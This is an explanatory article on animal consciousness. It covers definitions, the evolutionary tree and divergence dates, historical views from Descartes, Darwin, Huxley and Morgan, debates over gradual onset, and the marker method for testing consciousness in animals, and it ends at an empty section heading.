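# How old consciousness is and how many animals have it

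## What is being claimed, and a short guide to the animal family tree

Animal consciousness is the capacity of animals to have experiences, such as seeing a colour, feeling warm or being in pain, and not just to react to light, heat or injury. Humans have this capacity, and few people doubt that dogs and chimpanzees do. Which other animals have it is an open question in biology and philosophy. Many researchers now think a simple form of consciousness is hundreds of millions of years old, and that all vertebrates (animals with backbones) and many invertebrates have it. Some think only mammals and birds are conscious, others think every animal is, and some doubt that the question has a definite answer.

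In 2024, more than 500 scholars signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. They judged that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds. They also held that consciousness is at least a "realistic possibility" in all other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including insects, crabs and octopuses. This means that we can't dismiss the chance that crabs, for example, are conscious, given the evidence, which is a much weaker claim than that they are conscious. The practical stakes are still large, because people kill trillions of animals every year for food, research and other purposes.

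### What the words mean

Some of the disagreement about animal consciousness is about what the word "conscious" means. It can mean awake, or able to perceive things and respond to them, and hardly anyone disputes that a wide range of animals are conscious in those ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, the science and philosophy of the subject have concentrated on two other meanings, access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness.

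The philosopher Ned Block coined the term "access consciousness" in 1995. A mental representation is access conscious if it is available for reasoning and the rational control of action. A driver who notices a red light and can use that information to brake or change her route has access consciousness of the light. Speech is good evidence of access consciousness in humans, but access consciousness does not require speech.

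Phenomenal consciousness is having experience at all. The usual description, from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats, is that a creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is something it is like to have toothache. A thermostat registers the temperature and acts on it, but there is presumably nothing it is like to be one. People who ask whether a bee is conscious are normally asking about phenomenal consciousness.

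We can imagine access without experience, so showing that an animal reasons about what it perceives does not prove that it feels anything, though it may be evidence that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares access and experience to fever and influenza. Either can occur without the other, but a fever is still a reason to suspect influenza. Much of the research on animals depends on this point, because experimenters can only observe how an animal learns, attends and chooses.

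Self-consciousness, the awareness of oneself as a being that lasts through time, is a separate matter and comes in many grades. These range from an animal registering that the scene moved because it turned its own head to a person thinking of herself as a character in the story of her life. The simplest grades are probably very common among animals, and the storytelling kind may be uniquely human. On most views, a creature can be in pain without any thought about itself. On some "higher-order" theories, though, an experience is conscious only if the creature also represents its own mental state. Critics object that such theories would imply that a great many animals aren't conscious.

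Minimal consciousness is the simplest form of phenomenal consciousness, and it doesn't require language, reflection or a sense of self. An animal whose entire mental life was a vague feeling of warmth would have it. Claims that consciousness is very old, or that snails might have it, are about minimal consciousness, so they could be true even if snails have no thoughts.

Authors use "sentience" in two senses. Some mean phenomenal consciousness of any kind. Others mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The good or bad quality of an experience is its valence. An animal whose only experiences were visual, and neither pleasant nor unpleasant, would be sentient only in the broad sense. Discussions of animal welfare law usually stress the narrow sense, which is also more useful because "phenomenal consciousness" already means the broad one.

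Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. Specialised receptors respond to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals and send signals onward, and the animal may pull away as a result. Unlike pain, nociception does not have negative valence by definition. In humans these signals often lead to pain, but the two can occur separately. A hand jerks back from a hot pan through a circuit in the spinal cord, before the pain arrives. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley described frogs that went on making much the same reflex movements after he had cut the spinal cord or removed large parts of the brain. He assumed that a frog without a brain could feel nothing, and inferred that consciousness makes no difference to behaviour. The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, since some behaviour can occur without consciousness even if other behaviour cannot. The frogs do illustrate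 that a reaction to harm is poor evidence of pain when a reflex could produce it. Nociception is widespread among animals, including insects, but finding it in a species does not settle whether that species feels pain.

### Widespread, ancient, and a matter of degree

People often combine the claims that consciousness is widespread, that it is ancient, and that it differs between species only in degree. Each could be true or false regardless of the others.

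Powered flight is widespread today because it evolved separately in insects, birds and bats. Consciousness could have a similar history. If it arose independently in mammals, birds, octopuses and bees, each time within the last hundred million years, and all of them were equally conscious, it would be widespread without being especially old or coming in degrees.

Suppose instead that consciousness arose only once, in the first vertebrates about 500 million years ago. It would be ancient, but it would not be widespread in the sense most people have in mind, because it would be missing from insects, crustaceans, molluscs and worms, which make up the great majority of animal species.

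If only the great apes were conscious, and humans were more conscious than gorillas, consciousness would be a matter of degree but also rare and, by geological standards, recent.

Ranking a crow above or below an octopus in degree of consciousness would require a single scale, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is pessimistic about researchers ever agreeing on one. It might be more realistic to describe each species along several dimensions without combining them into one score. An octopus might have richer experiences of touch than a crow and a weaker sense of time, and then the question of which is more conscious may have no answer. Darwin's thesis of mental continuity between species bears most directly on degree, and much less directly on how many animals are conscious or how long they have been.

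### The distribution question and the problem of other minds

The distribution question is which animals besides humans are conscious. Philosophers distinguish it from the phenomenological question, which is what those animals' experiences are like. Nagel's essay is about the phenomenological question. He took for granted that bats have experiences and argued that objective science could not tell us what it is like to perceive the world by echolocation. One can agree with him and still think that we can find out whether bats, or bees, have experiences.

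Both questions run into the problem of other minds. Nobody can directly observe another creature's experience, whether it is a neighbour's or a bee's. Our confidence that other people are conscious probably rests at least partly on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what we observe. People describe their experiences, compare them and argue over fine differences. They also wince, smile and flinch in ways that mostly fit their words. The hypothesis that other people have experiences broadly like our own, with similar causes and effects, explains all this well. The alternative is that they are "zombies" in the philosophers' sense, beings that behave as we do and experience nothing, and that all of them are somehow under the delusion that they have experiences. This explains very little, and nobody acts as if it were true.

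Sensible people do act on doubts about whether a fish is conscious, unlike doubts about other people. A fish can flee, hide or stop feeding, but it cannot report a feeling for us to check against its behaviour, and the match between report and behaviour is a large part of why the case for consciousness in other people is so strong. A bee's brain is also tiny and organised differently from ours, so even behaviour very like ours might come from quite different machinery. Researchers have tried to teach animals to talk, mainly great apes and to some extent parrots and dolphins, but no animal has conversed well enough to settle the matter.

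Some scientists conclude that the evidence will always fall short. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux treats verbal report as the gold standard and has warned against "nonverbal behavioral guesstimates". The animal welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins has written that the mystery of consciousness remains, however much we might want to solve it. Both positions concern the quality of the evidence and do not imply that animals lack consciousness.

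A reasonable reply is that the privacy of experience supports scepticism about the phenomenological question at most. Concluding that science cannot answer the distribution question requires another premise, that consciousness explains nothing a creature does except talk. If consciousness helps to explain how an animal learns or weighs up a danger, then those behaviours can be evidence of consciousness in an animal that never speaks. The search for markers is based on this reasoning. Markers are behaviours or brain features that raise the probability of consciousness without proving it. Whether the reply succeeds depends on what consciousness does, and researchers agree on very little about that.

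### The family tree

An experiment on bees is primarily evidence about bees. To draw conclusions from it about other species or the distant past, we need to know how bees are related to other animals.

No living species on the tree is the ancestor of another. Jellyfish and fish, for example, both descend from an ancestor that was neither a jellyfish nor a fish. A feature that two groups share may be a homology, meaning that both inherited it from their common ancestor, or a case of convergence, meaning that each evolved it separately.

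*Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (Schultz, Haddock and colleagues, 2023) describes five major lineages that arose early in animal evolution and survive today. Sponges are mostly stationary filter feeders with no nerve cells or muscles. Comb jellies, or ctenophores, are soft marine predators that swim with eight rows of beating hairs and have nets of nerve cells. They look like jellyfish but are not closely related to them. Placozoans are microscopic flat animals. Cnidarians include jellyfish, anemones and hydra. Bilaterians, whose bodies have left and right sides, include everything else most people would think of as an animal, from worms to whales.

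Biologists still disagree about whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first, which matters here because it affects how nerve cells could have evolved. If sponges branched off first, nerve cells could have evolved once, after that split. If comb jellies did, then either sponges lost the nerve cells their ancestors had, or nerve cells evolved twice.

Schultz and colleagues argued for comb jellies from the arrangement of genes on chromosomes. They found groups of genes that sit on separate chromosomes in both comb jellies and the single-celled relatives of animals, but that have fused in sponges, cnidarians and bilaterians and, in four cases, mixed together. Such mixing is very unlikely to reverse, so these three lineages appear to have inherited it from an ancestor that comb jellies did not share. Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*,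 replied that the statistical test had treated all the species as equally distant from each other and so exaggerated the significance of the gene groups. His recalculation did not support several of the proposed fusions. Thorp (2026), in *Retraction of Research Article*, announced that *Science* was withdrawing a recent paper in favour of sponges, at the request of its two authors, because of errors in the analysis. Spang and Pisani (2026), in *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, regard the debate as far from settled.

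The bilaterians contain nearly all the animals that feature in arguments about consciousness. Vertebrates belong to one side of the group, the deuterostomes, along with starfish and sea urchins, although recent genetic analyses have raised doubts about whether the deuterostomes form a single natural branch. The other side, the protostomes, has two large divisions:

- The moulting animals, or Ecdysozoa, include the arthropods (insects, spiders, crabs and their relatives) and the nematodes, or roundworms.
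- The Spiralia include the molluscs, and therefore both snails and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish), together with segmented worms and flatworms. Serra Silva and Telford (2026), in *Are interphylum spiralian relationships resolvable?*, found the branches between these groups so short that their order remains uncertain.

An octopus is more closely related to a garden snail than to any fish, and a bee is more closely related to a roundworm with about 300 nerve cells than to us.

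### When the branches parted

Dates for these splits come mostly from molecular clocks. Biologists compare the genes or proteins of living species, estimate how fast differences build up, and use fossils to convert the differences into years. A group's oldest known fossil gives its minimum age. A maximum age is harder to justify, because it depends on the absence of fossils from older rocks where they would be expected.

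Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, took their maximum ages from two Chinese fossil deposits, about 602 and 587 million years old, that preserve soft tissue well but contain no definite animals. This made their dates young. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, challenged the use of the younger deposit by comparing it with a very similar one from Mongolia. The Mongolian rocks also contain no recognisable animals, though they formed less than 550 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. The absence of animals from such rocks is therefore weak evidence that there were none. The team also doubted the older Chinese deposit, and when they took maximum ages from much older rocks, they got much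 older dates.

| Common ancestor of | Minimum age from fossils | Carlisle and colleagues | Lole Durbin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living animals | 574 | 613–593 | 791–746 |
| Cnidarians and bilaterians | 561 | 591–578 | 745–709 |
| All bilaterians | 532 | 582–569 | 692–667 |

*Millions of years ago. The last column gives the range of central estimates under three different maximum ages; each has a further uncertainty of about 25 to 55 million years.*

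The two sets of dates differ by a hundred million years or more, almost entirely because of the maximum ages, and researchers have not yet agreed how to choose between them. Carlisle and colleagues put the common ancestor of living vertebrates at about 525 to 495 million years ago. For comparison, Brown and Lahr (2026), in *What was the first animal that ever lived on Earth?*, date the first dinosaurs to about 230 million years ago and the trilobites, armoured sea-floor animals, to more than 520 million years ago.

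On either set of dates, the line that led to fish and humans split from the line that led to bees and octopuses well over half a billion years ago. If both lines inherited consciousness from their common ancestor, then consciousness is at least that old. If each line evolved it separately, it could be younger. Proposals that date consciousness to the Cambrian, which began about 538 million years ago, are compatible with both histories only if the split is not much older than the fossils.

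## Whether human and animal consciousness differ only in degree

Descartes discussed animal minds in a letter of 1646 to the English nobleman William Cavendish. Veit and Huebner (2020), in *Drawing the boundaries of animal sentience*, find three options in it:

- Only humans are sentient, because only language gives good evidence of sentience.
- Some other animals are sentient too, because their behaviour is too flexible for a purely mechanical explanation.
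- All animals are sentient, because the same biological mechanisms run through the whole animal kingdom, and differences in sentience reflect differences in complexity.

On their account, Descartes would not attribute consciousness to all animals because that would include oysters and sponges. He would not attribute it to only some because any cut-off in complexity would be arbitrary, and because an animal might behave flexibly without feeling anything. He therefore attributed it only to humans.

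In his *Correspondence*, Descartes discussed whether animals think. He noted that people walk and eat without thinking about it, and throw out their hands when they fall even if they have resolved not to. He held that animals match or surpass us only in actions of this kind, as a clock tells the time better than we do. He claimed that no animal uses signs to communicate anything beyond its own passions, and that a magpie taught to say hello for a titbit is only expressing its wish to eat. Because deaf people who cannot speak invent signs, he concluded that animals lack thoughts and not just the organs of speech. He admitted that animals' organs resemble ours, and that someone might guess they have a much less complete kind of thought. He replied that animals would then have immortal souls, which he could not believe of an oyster.

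In the same letter he wrote that dogs, horses and monkeys act out of fear, hope and joy, and that they can do so without thought. It is therefore unclear whether he believed that animals feel nothing. Cottingham (1978) points out in *A Brute to the Brutes?* that Descartes also described the human body as a machine, but thought that humans had a mind as well.

Few scientists now believe that only humans are conscious, and the belief has been unusual in world history too. Hindu, Buddhist and Jain traditions stress the continuity between human and animal minds, partly because they teach that a person can be reborn as an animal.

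### Darwin's evidence

Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871) contains the classic statement that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals, "great as it is, is certainly one of degree and ...". Darwin set out to show that there was "no fundamental difference" between the mental faculties of humans and those of the higher mammals. He conceded that the gap was immense, and that an ape might crack a nut with a stone but would never think of shaping the stone into a tool, let alone solve a mathematical problem.

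Much of Darwin's evidence concerned emotion. Like us, other animals tremble when terrified, and their hearts pound and their hair stands on end. Dogs seem jealous when their master pets another animal. Puppies and lambs play like children, and the naturalist Pierre Huber saw ants chase each other and pretend to bite.

Darwin also experimented in the monkey house at the Zoological Gardens. When he brought in a stuffed snake, some of the monkeys dashed about and gave alarm calls. He then put a live snake in a loosely closed paper bag. One monkey opened it, looked in and fled, and the others came up one by one to take a quick look. A dead fish and a mouse also frightened them at first, but they soon picked these up and examined them. Darwin thought the monkeys were both afraid and curious, much as people would be.

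This is good evidence of similar behaviour, but Darwin mostly assumed the feelings behind it, writing that animals "manifestly" feel pleasure and pain. He also used a ranking of human peoples, from "savages" up to Newton, to argue that mental differences can be gradual. That ranking was racist and false, and his comparison of species does not depend on it.

Darwin wrote that the gap in mental power between a lamprey and an ape is wider than the gap between an ape and a human, and that countless gradations fill the wider gap. But he thought that asking how mental powers first arose in the lowest organisms was as hopeless as asking how life began.

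Ten years later, in *The Formation of Vegetable Mould* (1881), Darwin described experiments on earthworms, which are much more distant from us. Worms plug the mouths of their burrows with leaves, and a person doing this would usually push a leaf in by its pointed end. Darwin reasoned that worms acting on a fixed instinct would pull in every kind of leaf the same way, and that worms acting at random would show no preference. Of 227 leaves he pulled out of burrows, worms had drawn in 80 per cent by the tip, 9 per cent by the base and 11 per cent by the middle. Fallen rhododendron leaves are often narrower at the base, and worms had drawn in 66 per cent of 91 such leaves by that end.

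Darwin scattered long, thin triangles of greased writing paper near burrows. The worms pulled 303 of them in, 62 per cent by the third nearest the point and only 23 per cent by the third nearest the base, although the base third has five times the area. To check whether the worms had tried the wide end first and given up, Darwin examined 89 triangles that had gone in point first, and only seven had creased bases. He concluded that worms have "some degree of intelligence".

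One of Darwin's own results shows how easily such a conclusion can go wrong. Pine needles grow in pairs joined at the base, and worms pull them in by the base, which works better because the two free points would catch on the ground. Darwin glued or tied the points together so that the needles could be pulled in easily by either end. The worms still took 85 per cent of 271 pairs by the base, and he inferred that something about the base attracts them. In this case, an apparent judgement about shape probably had a simpler cause. Even if worms do judge the shapes of leaves, they might do it without experiencing anything.

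### The continuity argument

Darwin's thesis suggests a stronger argument, which concludes that consciousness is as old as animals themselves:

1. Humans are conscious.
2. An unbroken line of parents and offspring connects us to the common ancestor of all animals.
3. At each step in that line, the offspring differed only slightly from its parents in body and brain.
4. Consciousness depends on the body and brain, so a slight change in them makes at most a slight change in consciousness.
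5. So no conscious animal ever had completely unconscious parents.
6. So the common ancestor of all animals was conscious, and so are all its living descendants.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Step 4 is much weaker, because small changes sometimes have large effects. Water cooled gradually stays liquid until it reaches its freezing point, then turns to ice. Brains might have a similar threshold, for example if experience needs signals to circulate in a loop that either sustains itself or dies out.

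The same argument would also make bacteria conscious, because the line of parents and offspring runs back past the first animals to single cells. Some people accept that, but anyone who doesn't has to explain where the argument goes wrong. The mistake is probably to treat small differences as no difference, as in the old puzzle about baldness. Losing one hair never makes a man with a full head of hair bald, but losing enough of them does.

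Nor does a conscious ancestor guarantee conscious descendants. Ostriches descend from birds that could fly.

A trait can evolve gradually and still be missing from most animals. Bats evolved from mammals that couldn't fly, presumably through many small changes, and the bones in a bat's wing correspond to those in a mouse's foreleg, but mice can't fly at all. Darwin thought that language grew gradually out of cries and gestures, but that doesn't imply that lampreys have a simple form of grammar. Consciousness might be more widespread, since it could turn out to be much more basic than flight or language. But the evidence for this would have to come from what consciousness is, because gradual evolution alone doesn't show it.

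Continuity gives us good reason to expect consciousness in our close relatives. Humans and chimpanzees separated only several million years ago, and their brains are built on the same plan. Denying that chimpanzees are conscious means supposing that everything necessary for experience appeared in that short time. T. H. Huxley thought it would take very strong arguments to show that something so complex began with humans.

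Veit (2023), in *The Explanandum*, argues that if consciousness evolved, we should expect it to come in degrees and varieties across the tree of life, like any other biological trait. This is a reasonable prediction about the animals that are conscious, but it doesn't tell us how many there are, since flight also comes in many varieties and many animals can't fly.

### Huxley's whistle and James's reply

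Huxley accepted that animals were conscious but denied that consciousness affected what they did. His evidence included the frog experiments described earlier. If an experimenter cuts through a frog's spinal cord, irritating the skin in front of the cut no longer makes the frog jump, because the brain has lost control of the legs. But irritating a foot still makes the leg pull away, even when the legs, their nerves and the attached piece of spinal cord are separated from the rest of the body. Huxley reasoned that if such purposeful movements could happen without consciousness, they did not require it.

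In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), Huxley generalised this to all behaviour. His best-known comparison, quoted in *The Spectator* (7 November 1874), likens consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the work of the engine but has no influence on it. He applied this to people as well, and called us "conscious automata". Philosophers now call the view epiphenomenalism.

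If Huxley was right that consciousness has no effect on behaviour, no animal ever does anything because it is in pain. Behaviour could still be evidence of pain, though, because the same brain mechanism could cause both. If the mechanism that makes an animal guard a wound also produces pain as a by-product, then an animal that guards a wound probably feels pain. It would be hard to find out which mechanisms produce pain, since pain would have no effects that an experiment could detect.

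The psychologist William James replied in 1890 that epiphenomenalism doesn't explain why things that damage us generally hurt and things we need generally feel good. If feelings had no effects, natural selection couldn't have produced this match, because an animal that enjoyed being burned and found breathing agonising would have behaved, and survived, exactly like any other. If pain makes animals avoid things, we would expect the match, since animals that felt pain at the wrong things would have died out.

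An epiphenomenalist can answer that the laws of nature happen to attach pain to the brain processes that make animals avoid harm. That is consistent, but it makes the match between pain and harm a lucky accident, and James's explanation is better. His argument is strongest for pleasant or unpleasant feelings. It explains less about why red looks the way it does, because swapping red and green experiences would not obviously conflict with anyone's needs.

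James started from human pleasure and pain, so his reply doesn't establish which other animals have them. It does give a reason to look for signs of consciousness in behaviour, although researchers still disagree about what consciousness evolved to do.

### Morgan's canon

Darwin's dog once growled at an open parasol on the lawn whenever a breeze moved it. Darwin thought the dog must have reasoned, quickly and unconsciously, that only a strange living thing could be moving the parasol. A simpler explanation is that unexpected movement startles dogs.

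In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it equally well. He accepted the usual method of studying animal minds, in which we know our own minds by introspection, infer that other people who behave as we do have similar minds, and then extend the inference to animals. But he thought people attributed too much to animals in the last step, and he meant the canon as a check on this.

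Some later psychologists took Morgan's canon to rule out animal consciousness, but Margaret Floy Washburn, in her 1908 textbook *The Animal Mind*, took it to mean that we should not attribute complex conscious states to animals when simpler conscious states would explain their behaviour. She even discussed what amoebae might experience, since nobody could prove that they experience nothing. It is fair to speculate on that basis, but the lack of disproof is not evidence that amoebae are conscious.

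Morgan's canon doesn't settle whether Washburn was right, because applying it requires ranking faculties. A feeling of thirst is simpler than a plan to find water, but it's unclear whether an unconscious mechanism that produces the same drinking is simpler than the feeling. The mechanism is simpler if we count mental states, but may not be if we count separate evolutionary events.

Suppose a human and a chimpanzee both nurse an injured hand and avoid whatever injured it. If the behaviour has the same cause in both, that cause need only have evolved once, in their common ancestor. If the human acts from pain and the chimpanzee from something quite different, the cause changed in at least one lineage while the behaviour stayed the same. The first explanation is simpler, which can be a reason to attribute consciousness to animals closely related to us.

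This argument is weaker for animals more distantly related to us. The common ancestor of humans and bees probably did not nurse its wounds, so any such behaviour in bees probably evolved separately and could easily have a different cause.

Even in our close relatives, it is hard to infer consciousness from behaviour that has the same cause as ours. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that much of what we call a fear response, in humans and other mammals, comes from a defensive circuit distinct from the mechanisms of conscious experience. If so, a rat and a person may freeze for the same reason, and that reason may not be a conscious feeling in either of them. Researchers therefore have to know which human behaviours depend on consciousness before they can make this inference.

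For much of the twentieth century, few American psychologists studied whether human and animal consciousness differ only in degree. John B. Watson, B. F. Skinner and other behaviourists refused to explain behaviour by mental states that nobody could observe. The zoologist Donald Griffin, who had helped discover that bats navigate by echolocation, revived the question of animal consciousness in the 1970s. In a 1981 passage that Veit quotes, Griffin defended continuity only by saying that, given our ignorance, we can't rule out that mental experience varies continuously between species.

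### Whether consciousness can begin gradually

If some organisms are conscious and others are not, then consciousness began at least once. It seems that either there was a first conscious animal, whose parents had no experience at all, or there were generations of animals that were neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious.

The philosophers David Papineau, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Eric Schwitzgebel all defend borderline cases of this second kind. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, because baldness doesn't begin at an exact number of hairs, some animals might have states in a grey area between there being something it is like to have them and there being nothing it is like. Defenders usually admit that this is hard to make sense of, but they think a sudden start to experience is worse. Nervous systems changed by tiny steps, such as adding a few cells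 or strengthening a few connections. A sudden start would mean that one of these steps switched on experience, although the animals on either side of it looked and behaved almost identically. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, is particularly interested in these beginnings, which he calls the "sub-basement" of felt experience.

Michael Antony and Michael Tye have argued for the opposite intuition, that experience is either present or absent. An experience can be faint, blurred or hard to classify, and it may be unclear whether an itch has become a pain, but a faint experience is still an experience. Huxley observed that consciousness grows from a "dim glimmer" in infants and in people waking from sleep, but a dim glimmer is already a clear case of minimal consciousness. When we try to imagine a state halfway between having an experience and having none, we always seem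 to imagine a weak experience, which suggests that there is no halfway state.

The intuition that consciousness can't have borderline cases is strong, but it may not be good evidence. Imagining what a state is like means imagining an experience, so we couldn't expect to imagine a borderline case from the inside even if many existed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett warned against mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. But the argument for borderline cases assumes that small changes in the brain can't have a sudden effect, and a small drop in temperature can suddenly freeze water, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. The case for a gradual start would be much stronger if we knew which brain property consciousness depends on and could see that it has no threshold.

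Peter Carruthers takes the more radical view that for a great many animals there is no fact of the matter about whether they are conscious, so the question of which animals are conscious has no answer to discover. He argues that we form the concept of phenomenal consciousness by noticing our own experiences, such as seeing a sunset or smelling rotten eggs, and thinking of them as "that sort of state". If consciousness is a physical process in the brain, this concept may loosely pick out a family of processes that happen to occur together in us, rather than one natural category. Other animals have only some of these processes, or have them to a lesser extent, and nothing would then determine whether their states are "that sort".

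Carruthers thinks we could know everything about a bee's brain and still not know whether the word "conscious" applied to the bee, because the word's meaning may not settle the matter. Similarly, someone who had only ever seen swans could coin a word for "that sort of bird", then learn everything about a goose's anatomy and ancestry without finding out whether the word applied to it.

Carruthers developed this argument using the global workspace theory, on which a perception is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems such as memory, planning and speech. Jonathan Birch objected in 2020 that Carruthers keeps the common-sense idea that consciousness doesn't come in degrees, but gives up the equally common-sense idea that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. Birch sees no reason to keep one and not the other. He also thinks it is too early to rule out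 a core broadcasting mechanism that humans definitely share with many other animals, which would give the concept of consciousness something definite to refer to.

Birch's second objection seems the stronger because it depends on something neuroscientists can investigate. Carruthers would still be right if the human workspace proved to be a loose collection of parts, and other species had some of these parts without the rest. But until we know whether it is, his conclusion is premature.

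Veit and Huebner recommend that researchers stop looking for the line between sentient and non-sentient animals. They note that the accepted boundary has repeatedly moved to include more species, and that cognitive abilities overlap across the animal kingdom, with no single trait separating sentient animals from the rest. They suggest considering that all animals may have a minimal form of sentience, varying in quality, intensity and complexity, and studying what each kind of animal feels. They say this would not mean giving every living thing the same moral consideration. *Where Does Sentience Begin?* (Veit, 2026) repeats the case against a sharp line.

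There may be no sharp line between animals that are conscious and animals that are not, but some animals could still lack consciousness, just as midnight is dark even though dusk has no exact beginning. Counting all animals as conscious would also draw a line, between sponges, which have no nerve cells, and plants. Kristin Andrews proposes that researchers presume all animals are conscious as a working method, but they would still need evidence to determine whether the presumption is true.

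### Profiles instead of a ranking

The idea of "degree" has problems even for animals that almost everyone agrees are conscious. Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton argued in 2020 that consciousness varies between species along at least five dimensions. Veit's chapter describes these dimensions and the tests they suggested for each. The table compares crows and their relatives with octopuses and cuttlefish, using some of the evidence that may be relevant to each dimension.

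| Dimension | What varies | Crow family | Octopuses and cuttlefish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail the animal experiences through each sense | Detailed colour vision | Fine touch and taste through the suckers |
| Evaluative richness | The range and subtlety of good and bad feelings | Researchers have studied whether moods spread between ravens | Octopuses are mostly solitary, so tests of shared mood hardly apply |
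| Unity | Whether the animal's experiences at one moment form a single whole | No thick bundle of fibres joins the two halves of the brain, as one does in humans | Most of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms |
| Temporality | How experiences connect across time | Scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when | Cuttlefish adjust what they eat to the food they expect later |
| Selfhood | Awareness of oneself as distinct from the world and from others | Some magpies notice a mark on their own body in a mirror | No convincing success with mirrors |

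*The behaviours are possible signs of conscious experience and do not prove it. The question in each row also depends on the animals being conscious in the first place.*

A crow probably has better memory and self-awareness than an octopus, while the octopus probably has a richer sense of touch. To say which is more conscious overall, we would have to decide how much weight to give each ability, and we have no biological basis for choosing. People are likely to favour the abilities that humans are good at, and the ranking would then mostly measure similarity to us.

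Unity is the hardest dimension to compare. An octopus arm can do a good deal by itself, and the animal may have one stream of experience or several, or its arms may contribute nothing to its experience. It isn't clear that any of these possibilities would make the octopus more or less conscious than a crow, rather than conscious in a different way.

Ranking animals on a single scale can also hide differences between several abilities. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal's body where it can see the mark only by reflection, and watches whether it tries to touch or remove it. Cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off larger fish, scraped at a coloured mark on their bodies when they had a mirror, but not when the mark was transparent or the mirror was missing. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that self-awareness comes in many grades, though the test makes it look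 all-or-nothing. Grey parrots and some monkeys, for example, can use a mirror to find hidden objects. The result of the mirror test also depends on what an animal cares about, and cleaner wrasse have an unusually good reason to notice a spot because they feed on parasites.

Birch and his co-authors call their profiles of particular animals conjectures, and they expect inferences to be stronger when several different tests agree. Leonard Dung and Albert Newen proposed a more detailed version in 2023, with ten dimensions and a distinction between strong and weak indicators of consciousness. The number of dimensions is partly a matter of choice, and researchers may never agree on one list. They can still compare species on one dimension at a time, which a single overall score doesn't allow.

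Darwin's thesis looks more plausible in this form. A human and a crow may well differ by degrees in how far ahead they plan or how finely they see, and there is no particular reason to expect humans to rank highest on every dimension. But a profile describes conscious experience only if the animal has any. Even if a bee's memory, discrimination and choices filled in every row of the table, we would still need some reason to think that the bee had conscious experience.

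## How consciousness is tested for in animals that cannot speak

Researchers testing whether an animal such as a bee is conscious usually start with humans, because humans can say what they experience. In this approach, called the marker method, they find out which abilities and kinds of brain activity go with conscious experience in people, then look for the same things in other animals.

Andrews, Birch and Sebo wrote in *Evaluating animal consciousness* (*Science*, 2025) that if humans and other animals behave in similar ways, and the best explanation of the human behaviour involves conscious experience, then the behaviour could be evidence of conscious experience in the animals too. The second condition rules out reflexes, such as pulling away from a hot pan. But people also protect a burnt hand for days because it hurts, so an animal protecting a burn is better evidence of conscious experience.

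The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares markers of consciousness to the shine and malleability that people used to recognise gold long before they knew about atoms. Some of their samples turned out not to be gold, but they needed samples to study before they could learn what gold was. A shiny lump was more likely to be gold than a dull one, though not certain to be. Markers of consciousness are also fallible, but they help researchers decide which animals to study next.

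Consciousness is harder to test for than gold was. Researchers disagree about which markers other than speech indicate consciousness, and they have no direct test to show when a marker gives the wrong result. People broadly agreed on the outward signs of gold, and chemists could eventually test any lump directly.

### How much theory to start with

*The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) distinguishes theory-heavy, theory-neutral and theory-light approaches, which differ in how much a researcher assumes about consciousness before studying animals.

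On the theory-heavy approach, researchers develop a complete theory of human consciousness and then apply it to other species. Daniel Dennett recommended this in 1995 because human consciousness is the only kind nobody doubts. Birch considers applying the global workspace theory, on which a conscious perception is broadcast across the brain. In a healthy adult, the broadcast reaches systems for speech, planning, reasoning and understanding other people's minds. No other animal has all of these. If consciousness requires all of them, only humans are conscious, but if any broadcast is enough, some very simple robots are conscious too. The theory gives no principled way to choose a point in between, because we would already need to know which animals and which brain-damaged people are conscious.

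A less demanding theory would cover more animals, but with weaker evidence. Birch calls this problem the "dilemma of demandingness". The best evidence comes from people who can report what they experience, and they have the full human brain that other animals lack. Merker's less demanding theory is that the midbrain, an ancient region below the cortex, is enough for conscious experience. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein have used it to argue that insects are conscious, because part of the insect brain does a similar job. Much of Merker's evidence comes from children born with severe damage to the cortex, who turn towards objects and seem to recognise their families. But these children cannot describe their experiences, and they have varying amounts of cortex left.

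The theory-neutral approach relies on similarity alone. The philosopher Michael Tye argues that if pain causes a certain behaviour in us, we may infer that it causes the same behaviour in an animal, unless we have a reason, called a defeater, to think the cause is different. But rats' spinal cords can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus even when disconnected from the brain, and Birch thinks it would be credulous to conclude without further argument that the spinal cord feels pain. Anyone who agrees must already have some theory of what a nervous system needs in order to feel. Tye argues that the lack of a cortex is not a defeater, but his evidence is the same children that Merker relied on, so anyone who doubts Merker's theory has reason to doubt Tye's conclusion.

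Any list of markers depends on theoretical assumptions about consciousness. Researchers who favour the global workspace theory look for attention, working memory and the combining of information from several senses. Those who favour integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on a system's causal structure, doubt that abilities are good markers and look at how the brain is organised. Including both kinds of marker is also a theoretical choice, as is leaving others out. For example, many animals resemble us in having a heart, but nobody counts that as a marker because hardly anyone thinks hearts have much to do with experience.

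### The facilitation hypothesis

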